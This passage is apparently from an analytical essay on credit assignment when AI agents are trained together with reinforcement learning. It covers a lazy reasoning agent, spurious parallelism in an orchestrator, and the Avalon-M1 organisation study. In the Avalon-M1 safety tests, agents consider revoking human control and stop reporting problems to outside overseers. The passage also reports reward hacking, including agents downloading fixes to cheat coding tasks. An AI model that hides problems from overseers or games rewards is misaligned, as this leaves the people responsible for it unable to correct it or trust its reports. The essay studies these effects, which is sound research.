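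After training, the reasoning agent often left its turn blank or merely copied and summarised its partner's message. To measure how much each agent contributed, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to that agent's turn and compared the model's predictions for the next turn with and without the block. A small difference meant the blocked turn had little influence.

Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero while its partner's grew. The pair's score on MATH500, a standard set of math problems, dropped from 75.0 to 74.4.

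People who leave work to their colleagues usually gain some rest, but the reasoning agent did not. Zhang and colleagues trace its behaviour mainly to a detail of the training formula, which divides each attempt's update by its number of turns to stop long conversations from dominating. If a two-turn attempt and a six-turn attempt both succeed, each turn counts for 1/2 in the short one and 1/6 in the long one, so training reinforces the short one's turns three times as strongly. This gives an advantage to conversations in which one agent contributes nothing, because they tend to be short.

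By the same formula, training penalises short failures more than long ones, although they write that it penalises short failures less. The bias should therefore favour short conversations that succeed and work against short ones that fail.

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues removed the division and added two bonuses. The first rewards a turn for influencing the next one, and is averaged over similar turns in other attempts so that it doesn't depend on one wording. The second rewards the reasoning agent for discarding its earlier work and starting again, if this makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. The table gives average scores over seven sets of maths problems.

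| Model size | One agent | Two agents, original method | Two agents, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55.1 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion parameters | 58.1 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

Correcting the formula wasn't enough by itself. On a set of olympiad problems, the smaller model scored 42.6 with the original method, 45.3 when Zhang and colleagues left the influence bonus out of their remedy, and 52.3 with the full remedy.

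The influence bonus is a local reward for turns that change what comes next, whether or not they improve it. An agent could therefore earn it by confidently misleading its partner. The reward for the final answer discourages this, because the pair loses that reward whenever the misleading turn leads to a wrong answer.

The lazy agent has no target of its own, so it isn't much like the steel buyer. But it weakens the end-to-end argument, because a pair rewarded for the right result still did worse than one agent working alone.

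### Training only the orchestrator

A simple way to avoid the credit problem is to train only one of the agents. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a system in which an orchestrator splits up a task and creates subagents to work on the parts in parallel. The subagents run on fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. Training changes only the orchestrator, so only its decisions need to be credited. The Kimi Team chose this design because the correctness of the final answer doesn't show how well each subagent did.

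The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

reward = λ₁ × (bonus for creating subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + quality of the result

Without the first bonus, the orchestrator tends to do everything itself, which the Kimi Team call serial collapse. An orchestrator that hasn't yet learned to divide a task well may do better alone. The bonus makes it try delegating anyway, which gives it the practice it needs to improve.

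But an orchestrator can collect this bonus by creating many subagents without dividing the task usefully, which the Kimi Team call spurious parallelism. The second bonus counters this by rewarding subtasks that subagents complete, although an orchestrator could presumably still score well by handing out trivial ones. The developers therefore reduce λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depends only on the quality of the result.

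They also limit the number of steps, counted so that adding subagents does not help by itself. Each stage counts as the orchestrator's own step plus the steps of the busiest subagent. If three subagents split 18 steps evenly, the stage counts as 1 + 6 = 7 steps. If one subagent takes 16 steps and the others take one each, it counts as 1 + 16 = 17.

Spurious parallelism is a small case of goal displacement. The developers wanted parallel work as a means, but for a time the reward made it worth pursuing as an end. The orchestrator used parallel work more and more over training, even as the bonuses shrank. Parallel work may have become useful, since on broad searches the swarm scored 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for one agent, and finished up to 4.5 times faster. An early habit could also have outlasted the bonuses. Giving the trained orchestrator tasks that one agent handles best would help distinguish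 these explanations, because an orchestrator that delegates only out of habit would still create subagents.

### Crediting subagents for their reports

Frozen subagents can't improve. And if the developers later run the trained model in both roles, the orchestrator has to work with subagents unlike those it practised with. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, therefore trained both roles together with a method called LEAD-RL. The group gets a single reward for a correct final answer. A separate model then reads each subagent's report, along with the evidence the subagent found and the correct answer, and labels the report helpful, neutral or harmful. The label determines whether the subagent shares in the group's advantage:

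| Label | Group's advantage is +1 | Group's advantage is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

The training program then scales these values down according to the number of subagents, so that creating more of them doesn't increase their total effect.

The labelling model isn't shown the orchestrator's final answer, so a subagent that found the crucial fact isn't penalized if the orchestrator failed to use it. The label can cancel the group's training signal but not reverse it, so training never reinforces a report from an attempt that did worse than average. A separate reward for good reports could reinforce such a report.

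The researchers compared LEAD-RL with two simpler methods on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions. All three started from the same model.

| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% |
| Orchestrator only | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% |
| Both roles, plain shared credit | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% |
| Both roles, LEAD-RL | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% |

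With plain shared credit, the subagents wrote fewer helpful reports than before training, as one might expect if training often rewards and punishes the wrong ones. The differences in correct answers are less convincing because BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so chance alone could move each score by about 2.5 points either way.

LEAD-RL's advantage in helpful reports may also come partly from training on such labels, since a subagent can learn to write reports that the labelling model marks as helpful. Training on the labels can't explain the decline under plain shared credit, because that version never used them in training.

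### One reward for up to nine agents

In a much larger experiment, *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to run as an organisation with a "CEO" and up to eight specialists. The CEO reads the task, decides whom to hire and writes a job description for each, such as "Data Engineer". The agents all run on the same weights. They share files and a message board, and any of them can read the full record of what a teammate has read and written. When an attempt ends, the training program adds up all the agents' rewards and gives every token from every agent the same advantage, so no agent receives individual credit.

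A deadline gives agents a reason to work in parallel, because an organisation that gets more done in time earns more reward. Zarov and colleagues extended the deadline from two hours to just over five during 200 training steps on 147 kinds of task, including software projects, betting and mathematical proofs.

The reward is partly individual. Training applies a small penalty for malformed or failed tool calls to the tokens of the agent that made them. Training also penalises an organisation that hires fewer specialists than its budget allows, which pushes the CEO to delegate, much as the first bonus in *Kimi K2.5* does.

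With so many agents and such long attempts, the shared signal is very noisy. Zarov and colleagues dealt with this partly by using large batches, which grew from 200 to as many as 900 groups of 16 attempts per training step. The average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, so individual credit is not always necessary. However, they doubt whether large batches would be enough for hundreds of agents.

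Much of the organisation's advantage over a single agent came from doing more computation. When Zarov and colleagues made a single agent write as many tokens as the organisation, it recovered about four-fifths of the advantage but took about three times as long.

### Hierarchy and peer review

The organisations changed their structure during training. At first, every specialist reported to the CEO. In software-building tasks, Lead Engineers rose from about 1% of hires in the first 80 training steps to 11% by the end. Specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as a peer's, and the CEO read it 25 times as often as the records of other specialists.

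The lead did about twice as much production work as the other specialists, and only 6.5% of its actions were coordination, compared with 31% for the others. Zarov and colleagues compare the arrangement to a surgical team, in which one person operates and the rest assist.

This has a drawback similar to one March and Simon described. When a team had a lead, the CEO looked at the other specialists' records 89% less often than in teams without one. Leads also received about five times as much text from teammates as they passed to the CEO. Unlike March and Simon's steel buyer, though, the CEO could open the underlying record at any time.

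The agents also checked each other's work more. The share of organisations with at least one peer review rose from 40% to 67%, and the share of hires with a reviewing role rose from 13% to 26%. Some reviews caught real errors. In one engineering task, an agent reported a design's score as 0.167681, a verifier recalculated it as 0.00148, and the first agent then found the bug in its own script. Other reviews were wrong, such as one that "corrected" a chemical structure another agent had read correctly.

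At least one specialist also planned or offered to help a teammate in about 10% of early attempts, rising to close to 60% of late ones. Unlike Selznick's specialists, agents trained on a collective reward have little reason to guard their own part of the work.

The hierarchy may not have come from the shared reward, because Zarov and colleagues built a CEO into the system from the start and the model had learned from text about human firms. They also fine-tuned the model on 38,374 examples from another language model before reinforcement learning began. The study didn't directly test subgoal identification, because it never gave a specialist a choice between its own target and the organisation's reward.

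### Refusing harm without reporting it

Zarov and colleagues also tested how the agents behaved towards their human overseers. They took ten saved versions of the model, from training steps 50 to 200, and ran each one 30 times in three scenarios.

In the takeover scenario, eight agents could revoke a human committee's control over them. In 300 runs, none of the 2,400 agents did so, although in every version at least 88% considered it in their reasoning. In the whistleblowing scenario, engineers came under pressure to sign a doctored safety report, and at least 99% refused at every stage of training. The cyberattack scenario was modelled on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The agents had an unsolvable task, and none joined when other agents pressed them to help attack a simulated service that hosts models.

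The results were different for reporting the problem to someone outside the group. For the first two scenarios, the table gives the share of runs that included a report. For the third, it gives the share of engineers who reported the problem.

| Scenario | Outside recipient | Step 50 | Lowest level | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Inspector-general or committee | 100% | At most 7%, from step 100 | At most 7% |
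| Cyberattack | Evaluations team | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Whistleblowing | Regulator | 68% | 36% | 53% |

In the cyberattack scenario, reporting had dropped to 20% by step 100 and stayed between 0% and 3% from step 150 onwards. Whistleblowing fell, rose back to 68% by step 190 and then fell again, with no statistically significant change overall. With only thirty runs, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, but the declines in the first two scenarios are far too large to be due to chance.

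Up to step 180, some agent considered alerting the evaluations team in at least 97% of cyberattack runs, so missing information doesn't explain the agents' silence. This share fell substantially only at step 200, to 70%.

The prompts are also unlikely to be the cause, because each version of the model faced the same scenarios. (In the cyberattack scenario, the agents applying the pressure ran on a different version for the last three tests, but reporting had collapsed before then.) Training must have changed something in the weights. In that respect the silence resembles an internalised goal more than contextual narrowing, though a habit of writing only to teammates would also produce it.

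### What might explain the silence

Zarov and colleagues call the pattern "insularity". They suggest it arose because training never rewarded the agents for reporting to anyone outside the group, but they say their experiments don't isolate this cause.

The suggestion is incomplete, because the lack of a reward for reporting doesn't by itself make reporting less likely in a situation that never comes up in training. The deadline could be the missing factor. Messages to teammates could help the organisation earn more before time ran out, whereas messages to anyone else used up time and earned nothing. The agents might have learned a general tendency to keep communication inside the group, which they then carried into the scenarios.

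Another possibility is that long training on difficult tasks weakens reporting whether or not the agents train in groups. Zarov and colleagues cite earlier work in which single agents reported wrongdoing less often when their tasks were more complex or offered more alternatives. Testing this possibility would require a model trained alone on the same tasks with the same amount of computation, which they didn't have the resources to train. Their safety tests also begin at step 50, so the results don't show how often the model reported before reinforcement learning.

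Cheating in training is a further complication. In one coding environment, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the original project or its fix from the internet. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Zarov and colleagues made 305 repairs to their training environments during the run. Rewarded cheating might have affected the model's conduct elsewhere, as it did in Anthropic's study of reward hacking, but nobody has tested whether that happened here. The recovery in whistleblowing is hard to reconcile with any of these explanations.

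A better experiment would train four models from the same starting point, two alone and two in groups, and reward justified outside reports for one model of each kind. If reporting fell only in the group-trained model without that reward, Zarov and colleagues' suggestion would look much stronger. Testing each trained model alone in the scenarios would also help, because people often fail to act when they expect somebody else to.

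Something similar happened in another test, in which a crew of eight was running out of air and two had to leave for the others to survive. In two of the 30 runs at step 200, the crew drew lots, but most of those chosen waited for the group to confirm the choice. Nobody else volunteered to leave, and the air ran out.

### Whether the agents became loyal to their group

Zarov and colleagues' games provide little evidence that the agents had grown attached to their own group at the expense of outsiders, which is one possible meaning of "insularity."

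In one game, eight agents in two teams could keep their tokens, give them to their own team, spend them against the other team, or put them in a pool that benefited all eight. Spending against the other team fell from 56% of tokens at step 50 to about 2% at steps 150–165, then rose to 10–12% by the end. The agents kept most of the tokens they no longer spent this way, raising the share they kept from 20% to around half, and gave some of the rest to their own team.

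The agents therefore became much less hostile to outsiders but did not become generous to them. The pool for everyone never got more than 1% of the tokens. Its share was already that low at step 50, so it can't be attributed to later training.

The collective reward also didn't produce a general willingness to work for the group. In the stag hunt game, eight agents each chose whether to hunt a stag or a hare. The stag paid more, but only if at least six joined in, while a hare paid four tokens whatever the others did. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% over training. In their reasoning, the agents focused more on the risk that others wouldn't join, but didn't become more openly selfish.

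In another game, agents could contribute tokens to a common fund. When they could punish those who gave too little, they contributed 94–97% of their tokens throughout training. Without punishment, the figure rose from 49% at step 50 to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and ended at 51%. If the shared reward had given the agents a lasting goal of serving whatever group they belonged to, their cooperation would probably have been steadier. Training seems to have taught them how to work together on rewarded tasks, which they could do without being loyal to the group.

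### Shared and separate weights

Avalon's agents differ only in their context, so the CEO, the lead and the verifier all share any drift that training has stored in the weights. But training can make the same weights produce different behaviour under different role prompts. ReMA's two agents also shared weights, and training still made one dominant and the other idle. If a drift depends on the purchasing role in this way, any copy given that role should show it, and should stop showing it when moved to the factory.

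A drift that appears in every role is harder to catch, because it affects the agents who are supposed to do the checking. Avalon's organisations reviewed their own work more and more, and in the last three versions tested, no agent in any run of the cyberattack scenario told the evaluations team. In the takeover scenario, at most 7% of runs from step 100 onwards produced a report. If the eight agents had decided independently, each one's chance of reporting would have been at most

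1 − 0.93^(1/8) ≈ 0.009

or just under 1%. Suppose a developer had replaced one of the eight with a model whose separate weights made it report half the time. At least half of the runs would then have produced a report, unless its teammates talked it out of reporting.

If agents have separate weights, each agent's weights could store a drift specific to its own job. A shared reward would correct this only if the drift lowered the group's score, and the correction would be slow and noisy, as with all shared credit. Using several models also helps less if they have a common origin. The subagents in *Kimi K2.5* have different weights from the trained orchestrator, but they come from earlier versions of the same model, so they share whatever its earlier training stored.

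### Where the group ends

Avalon's reward is the sum of what every agent in the organisation earns. This makes it a global reward for the organisation, but it doesn't include the evaluations team, the inspector-general or the regulator. If the system is defined as the company that runs the agents and the people who oversee them, the same sum is the local reward of one component.

The test for local–global alignment makes the difference concrete. Suppose an organisation notices a serious problem with two minutes left before its deadline. In outcome *a*, an agent uses the time to write to the evaluations team. In outcome *b*, it finishes a little more of the task. If *r* is the organisation's reward and *R* is the value to the company and its overseers, then

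r(a) < r(b) but R(a) > R(b)

The reward ranks the two outcomes the wrong way round, however well the agents cooperate with one another.

Training agents on a collective reward may remove conflicts between the parts of an organisation and still leave the whole organisation pursuing a narrow subgoal, as a single department might. The officials Merton described were also united, but their unity did not help the people they were meant to serve.

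Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding agents for outside reports, which would extend the reward's boundary. The Kimi Team's trouble with spurious parallelism suggests that a bonus for every report would produce many pointless ones. The developers could instead reward accurate reports and penalise false alarms, using test cases in which they know whether there is anything to report. But a model that had learned to seek reward, like the late version of o3, might report problems only where it believed a grader was checking.
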